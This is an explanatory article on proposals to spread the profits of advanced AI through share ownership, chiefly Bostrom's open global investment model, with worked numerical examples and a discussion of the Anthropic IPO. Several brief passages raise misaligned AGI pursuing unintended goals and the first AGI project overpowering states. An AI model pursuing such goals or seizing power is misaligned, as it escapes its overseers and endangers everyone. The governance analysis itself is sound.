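# Open investment models for sharing the economic gains of advanced AI

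## Why ownership matters if AI does more of the work

Open investment models are proposals to spread the profits of advanced artificial intelligence by spreading ownership of the companies that earn them. Most people live by selling their work. If AI systems come to do much of that work, more of the world's income will go to whoever owns the systems and the chips they run on, and few people own either. A government could tax those owners and distribute the money, but most of the proposals would widen share ownership instead. Anyone in the world could be allowed to buy shares, companies could donate them to a public fund, a law could require companies to hand them over, or every person could receive shares of their own. A related idea leaves ownership unchanged and has companies promise in advance to give away extreme profits.

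The backers of these ideas include a philosopher, a US senator and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Much of the debate is American because many of the leading AI companies are. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the United States has only about 4.2% of the world's people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most mental work.) A scheme that made every American a shareholder would therefore leave out nearly all of the world's population.

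### From wages to profits

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, software and companies.

An invented example shows how AI might lower the labour share. Dunmore, a small company, keeps the books for local shops, which pay it $1 million a year. It spends $700,000 on wages and $200,000 on rent and software, leaving $100,000 in profit. When Dunmore gives most of the bookkeeping to AI agents, wages fall to $300,000, rent and AI services rise to $400,000, and profit triples to $300,000. The shops get the same books at the same price, but the staff's share of what they pay falls from 70% to 30%. The difference goes to Dunmore's owners and to its AI supplier, which pays some of it to its own staff and keeps some for its shareholders.

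This would matter less if capital were spread as evenly as labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why it is far from that. Each person has one brain, and skills differ only within limits, but a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market. Once they have trained a model, they can run it on as much hardware as they can get.

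The usual measure of such differences is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all hold the same) to close to 1 (one person in a large group holds everything). It equals the average gap in holdings when each person is compared with every member of the group, themselves included, divided by twice the average holding. In a village of ten where one woman owns all the shares, the Gini coefficient for shares is 0.9.

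Suppose these ten villagers earn equal wages, and wages make up 60% of the village's income. The shareholder gets the other 40% plus a tenth of the wages, 46% in all, and the Gini coefficient for income is 0.36. If AI then reduces the labour share to 20%, she receives 82% of the income, each neighbour's portion falls from 6% to 2%, and the coefficient doubles to 0.72. Income becomes more unequal even though nobody has bought, sold or inherited shares, because most of it used to come from equal wages and now comes from the shares she already owned.

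Whether the labour share will fall like that depends on the kind of AI that arrives. While AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, Growiec and colleagues expect workers to keep a stable share of income. Their forecast of a steep fall applies to transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, though they define it more strictly as AI that can do all such work better than people. In their formal model, nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Wages could still rise if the economy grows enough, and they call it highly plausible only that workers will become poorer relative to owners. They also say manual workers may do well for a while if physical work proves harder to automate than cognitive work.

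Some of the gains can also go to customers. Dunmore held its price, but if rival bookkeepers buy the same AI service and start to undercut it, the savings go to the shopkeepers and Dunmore's owners see little of them. Bostrom similarly argues that where several AI companies compete, they may lose a substantial part of the profit that a single company could have kept. Competition at either level leaves less profit for any sharing scheme to distribute.

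Large economy-wide gains from AI are still a forecast. In September 2026 Growiec and colleagues wrote that AI's economic effects had so far been disappointing, except in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They put this down to slow adoption and to the investment and reorganisation companies need before the technology pays.

AI's productivity gains on single tasks are well documented. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reviews the main studies. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals, and those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that assessors rated 18% better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. Both studies tested systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Neither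 result determines who gets the money, since an employer can pass the gain on in pay or shorter hours, use it to expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, whom Marciniak also cites, found that freelancers have lost both jobs and earnings in work that text and image generators can do.

According to a headline that ran with International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) in October, third-quarter profits at large US companies in the S&P 500 were on course to rise by more than 30%, with AI giants dominating the growth. Some of that growth is one company's spending on chips and data centres showing up as another's profit, so it is a poor guide to how much AI adds to output in the rest of the economy.

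American family incomes do not yet show a shift towards the top. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), based on the US central bank's household survey, reports that median income rose 7% after inflation and mean income fell 6%, which points to slightly less inequality. Wealth, however, has become more concentrated. The richest 1% of households held 31.7% of it in the third quarter of 2025, a post-war record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). The main cause was three years of rising share prices. Investors are paying now for profits they expect later, so people who already own shares gain from the higher prices whether or not those profits arrive.

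### Who owns shares now

The richest 10% of US households own 88% of the shares and stock funds that households hold outside pensions and retirement accounts. The next 40% own 11%, and the poorer half own 0.6%. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) takes these figures from Federal Reserve data for the second quarter of 2026. By these figures, the average household in the top tenth owns about 700 times as much of this stock as the average household in the bottom half. The richest 1% alone own 50.9%, or nearly $33 trillion, as International Business Times reported from the same data.

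Including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share slightly, to about 82% by Liverance's estimate. The figures already include private companies, because the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* cover both private and publicly traded shares. The figure for the poorer half is the least certain. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* put it at 1.1% for the first quarter, and it had barely changed in a year. A real fall of almost half in three months is hard to believe, so a change in the estimates seems more likely. By either figure, the poorer half of the country owns about 1% of the stock.

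Yet stock ownership can be widespread even when it is extremely concentrated. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of American families owned some stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, and 19% held shares in their own name. Among those direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, because a few very large portfolios raised the average.

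US household wealth also depends more on share prices than it used to. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, household stock holdings rose by $10.7 trillion, which Liverance equates to 45% of the country's annual disposable income. If share prices fell, the same people would bear the losses in the same proportions.

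Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for US incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock. By this measure, American stock ownership is at least as unequal as ownership in a village where one person in ten owns everything.

Worldwide figures are older and rougher. Bostrom gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for global wealth, from 2022 data, and cites a 2023 report in which the richest 1% of people own almost half of that wealth. No standard database measures share ownership across the world, so he estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 based on financial assets being more concentrated than wealth in general. These data predate much of the AI rally.

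When a country has no AI companies of its own and foreigners own the AI and the machines, the profits go abroad and the national government has less to redistribute. Growiec and colleagues remark that inequality inside such a country is the same whether foreign shareholders or an autonomous AI keeps the money.

### What a share gives its owner

Dunmore has 100 shares. Ruth, who founded the company, owns 60, and Karim, who invested early, owns 40. If buyers would pay $30,000 per share, the company is worth $3 million.

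A share usually carries a vote. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the directors, who appoint the managers and decide what to do with the profit, so Ruth can choose the directors with her 60 votes out of 100. Companies can also separate votes from money. Bostrom describes a possible AI company with three classes of share, which all have a claim on profit but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If Ruth's shares had ten votes each and became one-vote shares when she sold them, she could sell 40 and still outvote everyone else by 200 to 80, while receiving only a fifth of the profit. The public could therefore own most of such a company without having any control over it.

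Shareholders receive money through dividends or buybacks. A dividend is a cash payment on every share. If the directors pay out half of Dunmore's $300,000 profit, each share brings $1,500. Directors can also choose to pay nothing, and fast-growing companies often do so for years, so an owner's gain appears only in the share price. In a buyback, the company spends cash on its own shares and cancels them. If Dunmore buys ten shares from Karim for $300,000, Ruth's 60 shares rise from 60% of the company to two-thirds, without her buying any more. A public fund that relied on dividends for income would get no cash from a buyback unless it sold some of its shares.

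Dilution is the fall in existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares. If Dunmore adds 25 shares to the original 100, the newcomer who receives them owns 20% (25 of 125), and Ruth's stake falls to 48%, so she loses her majority. Whether she is also poorer depends on what the newcomer pays. At $30,000 a share, Dunmore receives $750,000 and her holding keeps its value. If the newcomer pays nothing, the company's $3 million value is spread over 125 shares, and each is worth $24,000.

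| | At the start | Dunmore buys back 10 of Karim's shares | Dunmore sells 25 new shares | Dunmore gives away 25 new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60%, $1.8m | 66.7%, $1.8m | 48%, $1.8m | 48%, $1.44m |
| Karim | 40%, $1.2m | 33.3%, $0.9m and $0.3m cash | 32%, $1.2m | 32%, $0.96m |
| Newcomer | none | none | 20%, $0.75m | 20%, $0.6m |

If a company gives the public a percentage of its shares and then keeps selling new ones to pay for chips and data centres, the public's stake will be diluted too, unless the public buys more shares.

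Suppose the newcomer is a very small state with 2,000 citizens that received its 25 shares free. It could put them in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. Norway and Alaska built theirs on oil money. The fund needs a payout rule that limits how much it can distribute each year. One common kind allows a small percentage of the fund's average value over several years, so that one good or bad year in the stock market does not change the payment much. At 4%, a holding worth $600,000 pays out $24,000 a year, or $12 per citizen. If Dunmore still pays half its profit in dividends, the fund receives $30,000 a year and can reinvest $6,000. At 8%, it would have to sell shares every year to cover the payment.

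A fund that pays out 4% of its assets each year needs $25,000 in assets per person to pay each person $1,000 a year. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $8.5 trillion, roughly a quarter of the value of the stock that the richest 1% of Americans now own. Covering everyone on Earth would take more than $200 trillion.

### Buying, receiving and taking

The public can come to hold shares in three ways: buy them, be given them, or take them by law.

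People usually acquire ownership by buying it, and Bostrom's model of open global investment relies on this. Savers, pension funds or governments pay the market price, nobody loses property, and when the shares are new, the company raises money to build with. But people need savings to take part. The price also already includes the profits investors expect, so a late buyer does unusually well only if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market expected.

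People don't need savings to become owners if they are given shares. The founders can give away some of their own shares, or the company can issue new ones for free, which spreads the cost over all its owners, as in the last column of the table. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would get part of its starting assets from AI companies. How much the public gets this way depends on how much the donors are willing to give.

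A law can also make the same transfer compulsory, with the same numbers for Ruth and Karim as the gift. Under a stock levy, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, a company pays a tax in shares instead of cash. Opponents can call this expropriation, which means a government taking property without full payment. The objection matters in practice to anyone who hopes to spread ownership by purchase, because a saver in Nairobi or Jakarta will pay less for a share in an American AI company, or not buy one, if the US government may later take part of its value.

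## Bostrom's proposal for open global investment

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, companies build AGI, people anywhere may buy shares in them, and a government regulates the companies but binds itself not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", whereas most proposals for governing the development of AGI call for something new, such as a government crash programme or an international agency. He published the working paper in July 2025 and revised it that August. He holds the view without much conviction and says he developed it so that people could compare it with the other options.

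The model has five features:

1. Investors from many countries own the company or companies that develop AGI.
2. Legal and practical obstacles make it hard for a government to seize them.
3. The companies accept stricter internal governance than ordinary corporations.
4. They work within a government's rules for responsible AI development, and perhaps in partnership with that government.
5. Countries add international agreements wherever these are desirable and feasible.

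Ownership is more open now than when Bostrom wrote. In mid-2025, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet were publicly traded, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were private. Most people could own a piece of them only indirectly, through listed companies that had invested in them. Bostrom gives several reasons why some AI companies stay private. A listed company must disclose information that may help its competitors, its founders may lose control, and its managers might have to explain to stock analysts why they gave up billions in profit for an ethical reason. His suggested remedies include share classes with unequal votes and the public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

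Anthropic had both when it joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. The offering was only about 6% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, takes from press reports. The prospectus describes five share classes, and Vonk concludes from it that the new investors provide money but don't make the decisions. The listing also gives foreign shareholders no new protection from the US government.

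### The example of AGI Corp

To show what a fuller version would look like, Bostrom imagines an American company called AGI Corp. It trades on the stock market, and savers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds around the world buy its shares. He would encourage rival powers and their citizens to buy too, perhaps up to a ceiling such as 20% for any one country. He would also like charities with a mission to benefit all of humanity to own a significant part, either because they held shares before the listing or because philanthropists buy shares for them.

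AGI Corp has the three classes of shares described earlier, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The table combines Bostrom's suggestions about who might buy each class with invented numbers of shares.

| Class | Possible buyers | Shares | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone in the world | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | Citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI | 90 | 9% | 7.6% |
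| C | Founders and other key parties, perhaps only from those same countries | 10 | 1% | 84.7% |

With these numbers, a rival state that bought 200 class A shares would receive 20% of the profit and cast 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. Yet he suggests the United States could offer other countries access to class C shares in negotiations, for instance to persuade them to join its restrictions on chip exports. A country that refused could still invest, but it would have almost no say in what the company did.

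AGI Corp's board would meet more often than the board of an ordinary large company and have its own resources for internal oversight. The US government would keep its usual powers over companies in its territory. It could forbid an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, or require vetting of technical staff to guard against espionage. Other governments would regulate what AGI Corp sold in their own countries. If the company were a public benefit corporation, those governments could also sue it in US courts for neglecting its mission.

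### Protection from seizure

A government would be more tempted to take control of an AGI company than of most companies. The company might earn enormous profits and become central to national security, while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs. Nationalisation, in which the state takes over the company outright, is only the crudest way to take control. Bostrom notes that the US government already exerts a great deal of control over defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, usually without owning any of their shares. It is their main customer, issues their security clearances, stations its own employees at their plants and can order them to put government work first. It can also block foreign purchases or restrict foreign investors' votes. Controls like these could remove most of the value of an investor's shares in AGI Corp, even if the investor still owned them.

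Pledges are the easiest safeguard to obtain. Political leaders would promise at the start, and repeat from time to time, that they won't nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Their successors could break an informal promise without legal consequences, so Bostrom would prefer commitments written into laws and treaties. The company can also lobby, and it can hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, borrowing methods from oil and mining companies that work in unstable countries.

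Placing data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several countries would leave the US government with less to seize. If it seized the American part, the other countries could take the parts in their own territory. But each extra site gives spies another place to steal the weights, and Bostrom recommends dispersal only as far as security allows.

Bostrom's most unusual idea would let foreign countries switch off the American data centres. Each participating country holds a cryptographic key and uses it to send a signed message at regular intervals. The data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and the threshold is four messages, no country could halt the data centres alone, but any six could do so by withholding their messages until they were satisfied that the United States was honouring its contracts. The mechanism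 is only as secure as its hardware, and a government that had seized the data centres could try to remove it. The countries might also use it in a dispute unrelated to shares.

Bostrom also relies on the self-interest of influential shareholders. If politicians, wealthy families and large funds own shares, they have a reason to resist the company's seizure because they would lose money. Multinational companies sometimes bring in a prominent local family as co-investors for the same reason. This protection fails if the people who would run the nationalised company expect to gain more from controlling it than they would lose as shareholders.

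The model still allows governments to tax the owners. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom accepted that a government might, for example, add 10 percentage points to the tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Rates approaching 100% would be confiscatory and so incompatible with the model. He doesn't say at what point a tax becomes confiscatory, which investors would want to know before buying.

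### One company or several

In the AGI Corp example, a single company leads the field with help from friendly governments, which could subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive competition law so that it could buy those competitors. The model also works with several companies and no such help, which is closer to the present situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

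Bostrom thinks that whether competition between AGI developers is desirable depends on how dangerous AGI is. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and a better deal for customers, and investors who can't tell which company will win can buy shares in all of them. Competition is more worrying if AGI may turn out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A developer might then need to stop for some months to test its safeguards. It could do this if it had a large lead, but if a less careful competitor were close behind, it might be overtaken.

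The United States could create such a lead by licensing only one company and pressing other countries to ban competing projects. Bostrom lists protection against extreme concentrations of power as an advantage of both versions. This claim is less plausible for a single company with official backing, because only its shareholders and the government that helped it dominate could restrain it.

### The case against public projects

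Bostrom compares his model with three public ones. The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and an AI version would be a US government project. CERN is the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. Intelsat was a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Its member countries were shareholders and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in and used the system.

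The argument starts from what current power-holders would accept. The managers and investors of today's AI companies would lose from nationalisation or a well-funded international competitor, but they have little to fear from more people buying their shares. Governments would have to pay for a public project, whereas private investors can fund AGI Corp. Treaties also take a long time to negotiate, which matters if AGI is close. When Bostrom wrote, no government or international organisation was publicly known to run a leading AGI project. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an overview of the debate, estimates that his model would take months to set up and each of the public models would take years, though many of its ratings are its own judgement.

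His next premise is that open shareholding includes more people than a national project can. A US government project would shut out everyone who isn't American, and by Bostrom's rough calculation it would divide the gains even less equally than the stock market does. This premise is not an argument against a CERN for AI, which he grants might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers.

He also expects a company and a government to check each other. In a nationalised project, a single authority would make the decisions, possibly in secret. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, for example, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A CERN-style project might instead have too little secrecy, because its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and would work on models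 that intelligence services would like to steal.

The Intelsat model is the closest to Bostrom's, since its members invested for a financial return. His main change is to let private people and companies own shares alongside governments, which brings in private money and gives powerful individuals a personal reason to oppose seizure. Intelsat later became a private company, and its shares traded on the stock market from 2013 to 2020. Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat for AI may seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation because it would be a joint project of governments, and that its members might avoid US tax on their profits.

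The feasibility gap may also be narrower than Bostrom suggests. The research organisation Forethought has published a plan for an Intelsat for AI that would limit other countries' influence and let the United States make the day-to-day decisions, which makes it easier for the US to accept.

None of these models prevents competing projects. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own network, Intersputnik, and China could respond to AGI Corp by setting up its own project.

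### Would the host government keep its promises?

The model depends on investors believing that the United States will respect their shares. Bostrom argues that property law gives them better grounds for this than a treaty would. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war. In 1946, with the bomb built, Congress ended that cooperation by passing the McMahon Act. Formal treaties have also failed. The Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868, but the US military seized them in 1876–77 after gold was discovered there. Congress can override any treaty by passing a later law, and the other side then has no remedy in American courts. Property is better protected because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation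 when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

His own examples show how slowly that protection can work. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of the Sioux in 1980, about a century after the seizure. Japanese Americans, many of whom lost property while the government interned them during the Second World War, received $20,000 per survivor under a 1988 law. In 1935 the Supreme Court let the government cancel clauses that promised payment in gold, and later governments have frozen foreign assets under emergency laws. Bostrom treats such cases as exceptional, and for ordinary companies they are. But they tend to happen during wars and economic crises, and the period when AI begins to decide military power would be a similar time.

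The Fifth Amendment also protects less than the model needs, because it requires the government to pay for property it takes but doesn't forbid the taking. A foreign shareholder might receive the current market price but lose the later profits and voting rights, which were the reasons for investing in AGI Corp instead of competing with it. Winning in court years later would be worth little if the technology had changed the balance of power by then.

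Some critics doubt that the US government can make a credible promise at all. Bostrom replied that international investors still want American assets and that yields on long-term government bonds are not especially high. Both facts are evidence that investors expect the United States to pay its debts, but they are much weaker evidence that the government would leave alone a company that could decide a war.

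Others pointed to China, where property rights are weaker and the state intervenes more in companies. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. The same answer would apply if an American government broke its word. It defends the model as an ideal but weakens the case that the model is feasible, which is supposed to be its main advantage over the public projects.

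### Would shareholders stop racing?

Bostrom hopes that countries with a stake in AGI Corp will feel less need to build AGI themselves. In a February 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he described the idea as cross-investment. If Chinese investors hold shares in American AI companies and Americans hold shares in Chinese ones, each side gains something from the other's success.

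Owning shares in AGI Corp could reduce a rival state's incentive to race without eliminating it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the state has a 30% chance of beating AGI Corp and the winner's profits are worth 100. If the state owns no shares, its expected profit is 30 from racing and nothing from stepping back. If it owns 20% of AGI Corp, it gets 20 from stepping back. Its expected profit from racing is 44, which is 30 from its own chance of winning plus 14 from its share of the profits in the 70% of cases where AGI Corp wins. Racing is still more profitable, but its advantage falls from 30 to 24.

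Now suppose that racing also creates a danger of disaster, which the state counts as a loss of 25. Without shares, the state would still race, for a net gain of 5, but with shares it would stop, because racing would leave it worse off by 1. So a stake of this size changes the decision only when the danger alone is almost enough to stop the state from racing. This fits Bostrom's claim that investment is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their projects, but might make the difference if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous.

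The example leaves out military power, which foreign shareholders don't receive as a dividend. Bostrom thinks the United States may refuse to sell its most capable systems abroad. He accepts that China might therefore build its own even if it owned many shares and trusted the US to honour them. The example also treats a state and its investors as a single actor, though a government may be willing to sacrifice its citizens' investments.

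US-managed funds already own stakes in Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba and had increased them by December 2025, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms draw US investments* (2025). The US and China continued to compete. These are ordinary fund investments, so they are weak evidence of what a 20% national stake would do.

### Profit-seeking owners and catastrophic risk

Shareholders can lose no more money than they paid for their shares, while an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, so they may accept risks that the public would refuse. Bostrom answers that AGI would affect its owners' lives so deeply that they would probably push the company to consider more than profit. This pressure would help with dangers the owners can see and expect to share, but less so when they disagree about how large the danger is or when most of the harm would fall on other people.

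In the discussion of the paper, one reader cited tobacco and fossil fuels as industries in which profit led people to act against the public interest. Bostrom replied that government officials and heads of charities misuse their positions too, and that the objection holds only if there is some reason to think companies are worse. He added that under his model either the company or the host government can veto building a dangerous system, whereas in a state project only the government decides.

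Each veto has a weakness that Bostrom partly acknowledges. Where several companies compete, one company's refusal may only leave the market to another. If AI advances very quickly, governments can't write rules fast enough, so he suggests that officials might have to work inside the company and judge cases as they arise. Working more closely together would make the company's and the government's vetoes less independent.

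Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the larger worry that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to overpower every state. Whoever controlled the project would then govern the world in practice, a role that company boards were not made for. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and even a board that kept control would answer to the largest shareholders. For this scenario Forethought prefers a project under a coalition of democratic governments, though it holds this view weakly and doesn't claim that such a project is best overall.

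It also argues that a private company is less likely than a government to reach such dominance, because the company's own government would see it coming and take control, probably in haste and without involving other countries. Bostrom's model needs to prevent both a company's dominance and this kind of takeover. The host government must be strong enough to stop a dangerous company, but it must never use that strength to take over a valuable one.

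The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that open investment would legitimise the rewards of AGI companies' founders and early investors, who in Dai's view have made a catastrophe more likely. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to add to the danger. The company's valuation has since grown about 1,500-fold, though early investors have gained less than that because later share sales diluted their stakes. Bostrom replied that the founders and investors acted under the existing rules, that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards, and that moral praise or blame may be a better response.

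Bostrom's paper does not address whether anyone should build AGI. He agrees that his model would be the wrong choice for people who want to stop AGI altogether. He told one such critic that he thinks people are more likely to succeed in aligning AI than in shutting it down.

Bostrom intends the model for the years before superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. He hopes that by then it will be easier to see what should come next, perhaps with advice from AI systems. Intelsat's members had a binding agreement to renegotiate its structure after a set number of years, and Forethought recommends the same for an AGI project. But open global investment sets no date for renegotiation, and its shares don't expire. The safeguards that protect AGI Corp's owners from seizure could also help them resist a replacement for the model.

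## Who gains when anyone may buy AI shares

Bostrom bases his claim that open shareholding would spread the gains of AGI more widely than an American national project on two Gini coefficients. He assumes the fairest possible national project, in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. Since Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, he calculates a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

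If a fraction p of a population owns everything in equal parts, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. With an average holding of 1, each owner has 1/p. Two people picked at random have different holdings only if exactly one of them is an owner, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and the gap between them is then 1/p. The average gap is therefore 2(1 − p). The Gini coefficient is this average gap divided by twice the average holding, which is 1 − p. It is 0.9 for the village where one woman in ten owned all the shares, and 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, for the American national project.

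By the same rule, a coefficient of 0.91 means that ownership is as unequal as it would be if 9% of the world's people, some 740 million, owned everything in equal shares and the rest owned nothing. Ownership is more equal under open shareholding in this comparison, but it would still be highly concentrated.

### What the two coefficients leave out

The poorest half of humanity gets almost nothing either way. With a coefficient of 0.91, they can own at most 4.5% of the shares, and only if one person owns 91% and everyone else owns an equal amount. The real figure is surely far lower, since even the poorer half of Americans own only about 1% of American stock.

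The coefficients also don't show who the owners are. A poor family in Ohio would have a full stake in Bostrom's national project and probably none in an open market. A rich family in Munich would have no stake in the national project but would probably own shares in an open market. Moving from the national project to open shareholding therefore spreads the gains across more countries, partly at the expense of poor Americans.

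By Bostrom's measure, the American project could be as equal as the stock market if it gave 5% of its profits to everyone in the world in equal amounts and divided the rest among Americans. The equal payments add nothing to the differences between people, so the coefficient would fall by 5%, from 0.958 to 0.91. The poorest half of the world would receive 2.5% of the profits without having to buy anything.

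Bostrom argues that taxes further strengthen the case for open investment. The host country would tax the companies, the shareholders' countries would tax dividends and capital gains, and the revenue would fund services or payouts for people who own no shares. But a country with neither AI companies nor shareholders in them would collect little.

His estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 also covers shares of all kinds. Founders, employees and early investors own large parts of the AI companies, so AI shares could be more concentrated than shares in general.

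### What a buyer gains at a fair price

Buying a share also does not by itself make someone richer. A price is fair when it equals the share's expected future payouts, discounted for delay and risk. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares at a fair price exchanges $1,000 in cash for something worth $1,000, so the existing owners transfer no wealth to them. The buyer can expect a return, but it is the normal reward for waiting and taking risks, which other investments also offer.

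Existing owners may benefit most from opening the market, because more buyers can mean a higher price. When Anthropic listed, its seven co-founders sold 23.65 million shares at $83 each, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide based on the company's final prospectus. The sale brought them almost $2 billion.

A buyer who pays a fair price for AI shares can still get valuable protection against losing wages to AI. Suppose Sari and Budi each earn $6,000 a year at a call centre in Jakarta. An AI boom has a one in four chance of happening within the year, and it would cut their pay to $4,000 each. Sari has $1,000 in savings and Budi has none. In a bank, her savings would grow to $1,050. In AI shares, they would become $2,700 in a boom and $500 otherwise. That also averages $1,050, so the shares are fairly priced.

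| Pay plus savings at the end of the year | AI boom (1 chance in 4) | No boom (3 chances in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sari, with $1,000 in the bank | $5,050 | $7,050 | $6,550 |
| Sari, with $1,000 in AI shares | $6,700 | $6,500 | $6,550 |
| Budi, with no savings | $4,000 | $6,000 | $5,500 |

The shares leave Sari with nearly the same amount whatever happens, though they don't make her richer on average. She has $550 less in the more likely case, when she keeps her full pay, and $1,650 more when she doesn't. Budi ends up with the same amount whether or not the law lets him buy. In a boom, the gap between the two households is $1,050 if Sari keeps her money in the bank and $2,700 if she buys the shares. Open ownership can therefore increase inequality among workers.

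She also has little protection against lost pay. If the boom permanently cut her pay by $2,000 a year, she would need $50,000 in shares paying 4% a year to replace that income. To have that much after the boom, she would have to invest about $18,500, more than three years' pay, before it began.

The insurance may at least be cheap. Wealthy investors own most shares, and many of them would do well in an AI boom anyway. AI shares add to their existing risk, so they may demand a higher average return before they buy. Sari would earn that same return, even though the shares reduce her risk.

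But the insurance can fail to pay. If several AI companies compete hard, the savings may go to the call centre's clients, and Sari could lose wages while her shares stagnate. The company she picked might lose to a competitor, or the host government might take part of its value. A fund that holds many AI companies would spare her from having to pick the winner, but it wouldn't remove the other two risks.

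Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people like Budi. When a charity does this at the market price, its donors pay for the gift and the AI company gives up nothing.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that AGI creates so much wealth that its division hardly matters. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this possibility. Donors may behave differently after such a change, many people care about having more than others, and a promise of solar systems is unlikely to reassure a worried government today. A share in an AI company gives a more definite claim, but only to people who can afford to buy one.

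### Who can buy today

By December 2026, investors could buy shares in most of the leading American AI developers on the stock market. Alphabet and Meta had been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic raised more in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*.

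OpenAI is the main exception. *The State Buys In* (UAO, 2026), a briefing for large investors, cites a June Reuters report that OpenAI might delay its listing to 2027. In November, *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络* (杨, 2026) mentioned press reports that OpenAI wanted more wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money, to join its next private funding round.

A private company can choose its shareholders. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that, before its listing, Anthropic said it did not recognise share transfers it hadn't approved. It also told the public to assume that any widely advertised offer of its shares was invalid. By the time ordinary savers could buy, much of the growth had already happened. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and six months later the offer price implied about $1.5 trillion. Excluding the new money raised in the listing,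 this was a rise of more than 40%.

Savers who got shares in the offering itself did receive a small transfer, at least on paper. They paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, the 1.127 billion shares sold were worth $32 billion more than buyers had paid. This is the exception to the fair-price argument, because when a company sells shares too cheaply, its existing owners lose and the new ones gain. But most of the shares did not go to ordinary savers. Bercea reports that individual investors worldwide received less than 20% of the shares sold, which is at most about 1.5% of the company.

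Anyone in the world may now buy Anthropic shares if a broker will sell them, but the company made its public offering in only 15 countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and nine other European countries. All 15 are rich, and together they have about a tenth of the world's people.

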